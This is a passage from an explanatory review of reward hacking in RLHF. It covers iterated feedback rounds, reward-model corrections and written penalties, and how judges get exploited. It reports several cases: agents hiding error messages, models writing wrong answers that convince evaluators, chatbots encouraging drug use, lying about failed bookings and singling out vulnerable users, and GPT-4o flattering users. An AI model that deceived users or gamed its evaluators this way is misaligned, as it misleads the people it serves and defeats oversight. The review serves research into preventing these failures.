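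For *Llama 2*, annotators wrote 27,540 demonstrations. The researchers then examined 180 examples and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the handwritten ones. They concluded that they could put more of the annotators' time into comparing answers rather than writing them.

Comparisons also bring diminishing returns, because a policy's answers become harder to tell apart as it improves. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time for replies from early models, but only 67% for replies from the weekly policies. The helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* was right on 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs in which annotators called one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% of those in which they saw almost no difference.

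### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

None of these projects measured whether overoptimisation shrinks from round to round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) did, using labels from a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, instead of from people. The policy had 410 million parameters and the trained reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, a new reward model trained on the labels, and the policy trained against it for 6,000 steps. The researchers ran nearly every setup eight times.

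In the first round, the gold score fell sharply once the KL divergence passed about 200, and dropped below zero. When the researchers pooled all the labels and restarted the policy from the supervised model in each round, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed every round. By the fourth round, policies kept a positive gold score even at high KL divergence.

The gains became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every setup, though the average scores partly hide it. The researchers also compared the full distributions of scores from the two models, which shows errors among the highest-scoring answers. In every round, these distributions drifted apart again at high divergence.

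#### Which labels to use

The researchers compared three training sets for the new reward model: the latest round's labels, an equal sample from every round with the total held constant, and all the labels. Training on all the labels worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Sampling equally from every round was slightly better than using the latest labels alone.

Pooling also gives the reward model four times as much data by the last round. The first round may look especially bad because its 1,000 labels are fewer than Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. The study has no run with 4,000 labels on the supervised model's answers, which would show how much of the improvement came from having more data.

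The runs that used only the latest labels are more informative. Their reward model had as many labels in the fourth round as in the first, and the policy started from the same supervised model, but the fourth round's result was much better. The main difference was that the fourth round's labels covered answers from a trained policy. This supports Bai and colleagues' finding that the benefit of fresh labels doesn't come only from having more of them, though this was the only setup with just four runs.

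Combining reward models from different rounds was a poor substitute for pooling the labels. With the smaller reward models, averaging their scores or their parameters did no better than using the latest model. With the larger ones, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one came close to pooling the labels by the fourth round.

#### Where the policy starts

Restarting each round from the supervised model was the most robust choice. When the policy continued from the previous round, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the supervised model, with labels sampled the same way, improved every round. Policies that started each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy improved steadily on average, but badly overoptimised runs did not recover.

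A better reward model may fail to repair such a policy because the policy tries too few alternatives, which also makes some cloned robot policies hard to improve. If 99.9% of a policy's answers share an exploit, low scores for the exploit rarely lead it to anything better. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to this loss of variety. The supervised model never learned the exploit, so it constantly produces alternatives.

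Restarting from the imitator therefore removes the exploit from the policy, and the new labels make the policy less likely to learn it again. The KL penalty contributed almost nothing here, because with a coefficient of 0.0001, a divergence of 200 lowered the reward by only 0.02 points. Restarting may also explain why old labels stay useful. A restarted policy first writes answers like those in the first round and only later answers like those in the last, so the reward model has to be accurate for both.

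The disadvantage is that each round discards what the policy learned in the previous one and keeps only the improvements to the reward model. Wolf and colleagues expect this to limit how far a policy can improve. The Atari agents kept the same policy throughout and usually recovered from exploits while labelling continued. Their reward model changed hundreds of times during training, so an exploit had less time to dominate the policy's behaviour.

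More rounds of feedback would not necessarily produce the ideal result, a reward model that stays the same when researchers retrain it on the answers of a policy optimised against it. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem under which repeated retraining converges to such a model, but the theorem requires that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a slight change in scores can make a completely different answer score highest.

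### Correcting the reward model without new labels

Fresh labels add answers that the reward model has never seen to its training data, and they shift the emphasis of training towards answers that the policy now produces. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to achieve this shift using only old labels. If the shift were enough on its own, later rounds would not need new labels from annotators.

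The weight given to each labelled answer matters because a reward model is a simplification. Suppose the true reward rises with an answer's length up to 100 words and then falls, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. If most labelled answers have between 50 and 100 words, the best line slopes upwards. Once the policy writes answers of 100 to 150 words, the best line for those answers slopes downwards. Giving more weight to the few labelled answers over 100 words would change the reward model's slope, but collecting more labels on the original answers would not.

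The method weights each labelled pair by how much more likely the current policy π is to write both answers than the supervised policy that originally wrote them:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)\,\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_{SFT}(y^-\mid x)}$$

If the supervised policy gave the two answers probabilities of 10% and 20%, and the current policy gives them 30% and 10%, the weight is (0.3 × 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.2), or 1.5. The reward model is retrained with these weights, the policy is trained against the new reward model, and the cycle repeats.

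Weighting the old labels cannot add information they lack. If the supervised model never wrote an answer of more than 100 words, no weighting will show that long answers are bad. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound reflects this by growing in proportion to the largest weight. The error otherwise shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so a largest weight of 10 requires about 100 times as many labels as a largest weight of 1 for the same error bound.

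The researchers tested the method on Reddit summaries and short chatbot requests, using about 278,000 labelled pairs and a gold model of 8 billion parameters in place of people. Over three runs with a policy of 1 billion parameters, the gold model preferred the policy's summaries to the dataset's reference summaries an average of 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Larger policies also improved, as did chatbot answers, by about three or four percentage points. A rival method collected new answers from the policy but guessed the labels by grouping similar answers. It averaged 57.1% on the summaries, so new answers did not help without a real judgement of their quality.

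The method also makes the latest policy the reference for the KL penalty after each stage, so the policy can move further from the supervised one. The researchers tested the changes separately in single runs on the summaries.

| Training method | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| Resetting the optimiser and the network that estimates expected reward | 60.0% |
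| Moving the KL reference, original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, one corrected reward model | 68.6% |
| Full method, two corrected reward models | 71.7% |

About two thirds of the improvement came from moving the reference, which is unrelated to the reward model's accuracy. The remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the variation between runs in the main experiment.

It is also unclear whether the weights produced those 4.2 points. To stop a few pairs from dominating, the researchers cap the probability ratio at 10 and raise it to the power of 0.001. Under this formula, no weight can exceed 1.003, and a pair that has become 10²⁰ times less likely still gets a weight of about 0.96. The corrected reward model is therefore almost an ordinary reward model trained a second time. A newly trained model makes somewhat different errors, which alone could disrupt a policy's exploits.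 The table doesn't rule this out, because the tests without the correction kept the original reward model.

These results suggest that when each round of feedback also resets the KL reference, part of the gain may come from the looser KL constraint rather than from new labels. The improvement levelled off at 74.9% after five stages, as one would expect if old labels contain limited information. A comparison with fresh labels collected at the same points in training would show how much they add.

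Moving the reference worked here, even though continuing from the previous policy failed for Wolf and colleagues. Ackermann and colleagues used far more labels and a penalty coefficient 500 times as large (0.05), so their policies probably degraded less in each stage. Continuing from the previous policy may be safe if each stage of training stops before the policy overoptimises.

Another approach that leaves the labels alone is to change the form of the reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build the score from a small number of non-negative features so that the reward model relies less on cues such as length. They report substantially less overoptimisation.

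### Repairing known exploits

The opposite approach is to collect new comparisons aimed at exploits a policy has already found. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested this on a model that replies to patients as a clinical counsellor. The reward model learned from about 30,000 comparisons based on clinical psychologists' annotations. As a separate check, the researchers used MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the counsellor from 1 to 6.

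When the policy was trained against the frozen reward model, its reward score kept rising, but its MindEval score rose and then fell. After 200 training steps, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start. It also asked several questions in one reply and repeated the patient's words at length. These habits are harmless when used once, but the policy used them in nearly every conversation.

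The researchers then built about 15,000 new pairs from replies written during training. The preferred reply in each pair showed none of the exploits on their list and scored high with the old reward model, and the rejected reply showed at least one exploit. The researchers added these pairs to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model on the combined set. They then trained a new policy against that model.

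The new reward model was 78.61% accurate on test comparisons, compared with 78.48% for the previous one, and the policy hacked it too. MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward score kept climbing. Test accuracy therefore did not show whether a policy could exploit the reward model. This fits the problem Bai and colleagues identified, since test comparisons contain few of the extreme answers that optimisation produces.

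Baldo and colleagues say the new reward model's exploits were mostly different from the old ones. Some were new, such as ending a conversation with a single word like "Night." That may be an overcorrection, because many of the new pairs trained the reward model to score wordy replies lower. But at least six of the 15 exploits on the second list closely match exploits on the first, including stacked questions, menus of options and long restatements of what the patient said. The repair thus failed to remove some old exploits and to prevent new ones.

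How the researchers chose the pairs may have contributed. A language model wrote the list of exploits and another identified the replies that showed them, so no psychologist judged the new pairs. Requiring a high score from the old reward model also meant that any exploit missing from the list could appear in the preferred replies, and training would then reinforce it.

The reward model was repaired only once and then frozen for another long training run, so this is evidence against repairing a reward model once and then trusting it. It doesn't show what would have happened if psychologists had kept comparing the new policy's replies. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that a few more rounds of feedback would have reduced the problem without ending it.

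### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues' own method, Dynalize, corrects the reward while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and their reward scores. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage and can add one written penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every new answer against the list, and the training reward becomes

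$$r(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that the answer triggers})$$

Suppose one reply scores 1.6 but triggers two penalties, and another scores 1.0 and triggers none. The penalties lower the first reply's score to 0.6, so training favours the second. The method drops a penalty once no reply in the sample triggers it.

The researchers compared this with training on the reward model alone, for counselling and short stories. They evaluated the stories with EQ-Bench, which has a scale from 0 to 100.

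| Benchmark | Training reward | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEval | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| EQ-Bench | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

The final policies trained with penalties scored higher than the best checkpoints from training on the reward model alone, so the penalties helped more than stopping early would have. The habits also became less common. Without penalties, over 90% of counselling replies showed at least one listed habit, and replies averaged more than four habits, compared with fewer than two with penalties. The policy trained without penalties eventually used the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt.

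The penalties also helped with the repaired reward model and in longer conversations with a simulated patient, where training on the reward model alone again led to hacking. Scores still fell slightly after their peak in both tasks, and the most common habits persisted at low rates.

The benchmark may favour the method. The model that wrote the penalties also judged both benchmarks, and no people rated the results, although two other language models agreed with its verdict on counselling. Nearly half of the late-training gain on MindEval over the best checkpoint from ordinary training came from one of the five criteria, which marks down repeated phrases and formulaic replies. The penalties target very similar faults.

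Dynalize is a form of continued feedback in which a language model replaces the annotators. A written penalty applies to every matching answer once it is on the list, whereas a preference label affects the policy only after the reward model has been trained on it. However, the method can penalise only habits that already appear in several answers and that the language model identifies as faults.

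## When the human judge is what gets exploited

Dynalize can penalise only the habits that a language model identifies as faults, and human annotators have a similar limit. New labels can correct a reward model that predicts people's choices wrongly, as with the agent that idled on the ladder. But if people approve of the wrong behaviour, a reward model that predicts their choices accurately will reward that behaviour, and new labels will reinforce it.

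### Why more labels can make the error firmer

Suppose an agent can do a task in two ways, and annotators prefer the worse one 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the worse behaviour a higher reward, by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With only a few labels, the reward model might still rank the two correctly by chance. The table shows how likely the model is to rank them incorrectly, compared with a case where annotators prefer the better behaviour 60% of the time.

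| Number of labels | Wrong ranking if annotators favour the worse behaviour | Wrong ranking if annotators favour the better behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

Training then turns a slight preference for the worse behaviour into frequent use of it. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the odds of the worse behaviour by e^(0.41/β). If the reference policy uses the two behaviours equally often, the trained policy uses the worse one 60% of the time when β = 1 and 98% of the time when β = 0.1.

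Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this amplification in general and point out that it nearly vanishes if the reference policy is already confident in the right behaviour. But this holds only if the penalty is strong enough. If the reference policy uses the worse behaviour 1% of the time, the trained policy uses it 1.5% of the time when β = 1 but 37% when β = 0.1.

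Asking several people about each pair doesn't help. If five annotators judge independently and each prefers the worse behaviour 60% of the time, the majority prefers it 68% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, so checking whether they agree doesn't remove it. Such a check could exclude the annotators who were right, because they are in the minority.

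Random mistakes do less damage. If annotators always prefer the better behaviour but press the wrong key 10% of the time, 90% of the labels still favour it, and collecting more labels makes the correct ranking more certain.

### Human annotators in the Atari games

Both kinds of error occurred when Ibarz and colleagues used human annotators. Human labels led to clearly lower scores than synthetic labels in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, similar scores in most other games, and a higher score only in Beamrider. The researchers had one human-labelled run per game with the full set of labels, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

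The annotators tried to guide the agent as well as judge it, by preferring clips in which it seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. These labels created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating useless behaviour, although such guidance might have been expected to help in games where points are rare. For example, if annotators favour clips of the agent walking towards a door, the reward model may learn to reward the approach, and the agent can keep approaching without ever going through.

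The annotators' own ideas of good play also caused the other faults. For example, they punished deaths in Montezuma's Revenge and valued hits over points in Pong and Breakout.

Ibarz and colleagues added random errors to synthetic labels to measure their effect. At their human annotators' error rate of 5% to 10%, performance dropped only slightly in most games but significantly in Montezuma's Revenge. That game produces few informative labels, so each wrong one probably matters more. Its poor result with human labels therefore came from both a shortage of informative labels and labeling errors, and collecting more labels would reduce only the shortage.

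Pong is a less clear case. Its score with human labels improved significantly when annotators supplied more of them, so the poor result must be partly due to too few labels.

Human guidance can also help. Christiano and colleagues found that agents trained on human labels sometimes did better than agents trained on the true reward, and suggested that people had rewarded useful intermediate steps. Ibarz and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their results on the Atari game Beamrider.

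### What judges can't see

Annotators who understand the task can still approve of the wrong behaviour if they can't see what happened. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video though it held nothing. People were still giving feedback while it learned this, but they saw every attempt from the same angle. If a fake grasp looks as good as a real one, annotators will rate the two equally, and the fake one is easier to learn.

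Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns from such judges. Let *s* be what happened, *o* the part of it that the judge sees, and *G* the true value of a sequence of events. The judge assigns a probability *B* to each sequence *s*′ that could explain *o*. Even with unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns

$$G_{obs}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s'\mid o)\,G(s')$$

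which is how good the events look to the judge on average, rather than how good they are.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, skipping it is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6 because the user doesn't know about it. Half of all attempts fail. An empty log could mean that the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. The judge thinks a hidden failure is only 10% likely, so he or she gives an empty log a score of 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

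| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |
| Tries and shows any error | 1 | 1 |
| Tries and hides any error | 0 | 2.7 |

The agent learns to hide errors, and collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of 2.7 more precise. Hiding errors would no longer benefit the agent if the judge believed that more than two thirds of empty logs came from hidden failures.

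Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, the software prints nothing when an installation succeeds, and the judge takes silence to mean that the agent did nothing, so the agent prints a long log that the user would rather not see. Lang and colleagues call the first fault deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that any policy RLHF favours over a truly optimal one must show at least one of these faults, unless it is truly optimal itself.

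The proof assumes that the judge's beliefs don't depend on the agent's policy. If judges knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, their average judgement of it would be correct. Lang and colleagues consider such judges unrealistic, but the result suggests one way continued feedback could still help. Annotators who discover a hidden error may start to distrust empty logs, and their later labels would then penalize hiding errors.

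### Wrong answers that convince evaluators

Text often contains everything a judge needs, but checking it takes time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters to imitate good answers, then trained them with reinforcement learning on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

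The researchers asked 35 people experienced in reading tasks and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after this training, without telling them which were which. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. The last column below covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

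| Task | Reward during training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model of people's judgements on this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | Model of people's general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

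Correctness hardly changed. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than if they had guessed. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. In the reading task, its wrong answers had more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

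Wen and colleagues did not use these judgements for another round of training. If they had, many of the labels would have rewarded the misleading answers.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training code. In the reading task, the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens before giving it to the policy. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the policy could hardly learn to answer correctly. Because the reward model received none of the passage, it could judge only whether an argument sounded good.

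When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but the passages still cut, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from restoring the missing text. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. They also found that the code had shortened about a third of the programming problems.

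Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of a realistic evaluation and that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole text either. But those judges had other ways to check an argument, and the study's own evaluators had the passage in front of them. The study is still good evidence that people struggle to catch errors in text optimised to sound right, but it is weak evidence that RLHF has this effect when the reward model has the information it needs.

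### Approval from users

People sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, even when they can see everything relevant. To measure how often reward models also score agreement higher, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

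They then generated several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. On questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to agree with the user's mistake, while on the others it made agreement less likely. The reward model's bias therefore predicted whether optimisation would increase or decrease agreement.

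*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove this bias, because a choice between two answers can't show whether the chosen one is better or just more agreeable. That is right if the extra labels repeat the same mistake, but it is too strong as a general claim, since the reward models already scored the correction higher on most of Shapira and colleagues' questions.

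#### Simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows most directly that fresh feedback can reinforce a fault. In each round, simulated users talked to the latest version of an 8-billion-parameter chatbot and gave especially good or bad conversations a thumbs up or down. The researchers then trained the chatbot on these ratings without a separate reward model.

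In the experiments, users asked a chatbot for support with a personal problem, help with a booking, advice about a risky action, or answers to political questions. The chatbot had already received safety training, but within a few rounds of user ratings it was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Each round made this behaviour more extreme because the users liked it.

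Most real users would not reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues also tested the personal-support conversations with a group of users in which only 2% did. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and behaved normally with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Language models simulated the users, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, so the results don't show how often this would happen in practice. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

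#### The GPT-4o update

Something similar happened with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

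OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. It believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It doesn't report testing each change separately, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed.

Users had also liked the new version in a small trial before release, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval, a decision it later called wrong. More feedback from the same users would have supported the release. OpenAI saw the problem clearly only after watching the model in wide use for two days.

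### Remedies aimed at the judge

#### Better-informed judges

The robot hand had the simplest fix. OpenAI drew thick white lines in the scene so that people could judge depth. It reports that this solved the problem but gives no figures. Chandna and colleagues provide a better measurement of the effect of giving the judge full information, which raised accuracy to 72%, but their judge was a reward model rather than a person.

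When judges can't see everything, researchers can build the judges' beliefs into the reward model's training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of their software examples, all of which ordinary RLHF had failed. The method produced the best policy in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the feedback could not distinguish harmful rewards from the true one, and the agent still hid errors. The method requires knowing what each judge believes, which is much harder outside a toy example.

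Careful judging takes a lot of time and money. At three minutes each, as in Wen and colleagues' study, the 6,800 labels for an Atari game would take 340 hours instead of about nine, and cost up to $20,400 at that study's pay rates. The 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would take 70,000 hours. Even three minutes wasn't enough for the reading task, where evaluators made errors in over 40% of cases before reinforcement learning began. The correct answers in that dataset came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

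#### AI help for evaluators

A language model can check far more cases than people can. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, using several sets of instructions. This often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no set was clearly best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, a subtler behaviour that the filter was worse at recognising.

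They also tried mixing in ordinary safety data. In the personal-support task, harmful behaviour changed little even when this data made up 75% of the total, but the chatbot scored better on standard safety tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

Detecting deception from a model's internal activity also worked less well than earlier results suggested. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that was nearly perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on programs from the RLHF-trained model. Other researchers have used language models to criticise answers, debate each other or write tests for evaluators. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most of this work had not measured how well such help exposes subtle, misleading errors.

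An AI judge can also share the policy's weaknesses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a policy and its evaluator may adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots.

To reduce flattery, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's mistake. Their formula gives the smallest penalty that keeps such agreement from becoming more common than it was before training. If the worse behaviour in the earlier example is agreeing with a mistake, the penalty is 0.41, which exactly cancels that behaviour's advantage. They did not test the formula, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced flattery. The penalty depends on a program that recognises agreement, which is harder when users imply their beliefs without stating them, as they often do. A policy could also learn to agree in ways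 the program misses.

#### Ratings based on outcomes

Another approach is to reward answers for being correct rather than for seeming correct to an evaluator. Wen and colleagues also trained models this way. For programming, they ran an average of 34 tests per problem instead of the two easiest. Correctness improved, and the models misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. But this works only when someone can check whether an answer is correct, which isn't possible for much of what people want from a chatbot.

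Delaying the rating is a substitute that takes fewer resources. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither of its statements reports a result from doing so.

Delaying the rating briefly can make matters worse. In Williams and colleagues' advice conversations, users decided whether to take a risky action and then continued talking to the chatbot. Those who took it had a good experience at first and gave higher ratings, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks and push users towards the action. The rating has to come after the harm is apparent. If that takes a month, a developer that waits for each round's ratings can complete at most 12 rounds a year, compared with about 50 under Anthropic's weekly schedule.

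#### Choosing which cases to label

Developers could save the expensive judgements for cases where ordinary annotators are likely to be wrong. The usual method, picking clips on which several reward models disagree, doesn't find these cases. Christiano and colleagues used it, and it made performance worse in some of their tasks. Disagreement shows where labels are scarce or noisy, but reward models soon agree on the wrong answer when annotators consistently favour the worse behaviour.

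A few expert labels can correct the reward model if it is known which comparisons mislead ordinary annotators. If ordinary annotators prefer the worse behaviour 60% of the time and experts do so only 5% of the time, the reward model ranks the two behaviours correctly once experts supply more than about 18% of the labels. If nobody knows which comparisons are affected, experts have to label 18% of all 6,800 pairs, which takes about 206 hours at ten minutes each. If the problem affects only 340 known pairs, they need to label 62, which takes about ten hours.

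Random checks can miss a problem that affects few users. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of them. Testing a reward model on Shapira and colleagues' questions, which contain deliberate mistakes, is more efficient because it reveals the direction of the model's bias before anyone trains a policy against it. But such tests find only the faults someone has decided to look for. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but their release process had no test for it.
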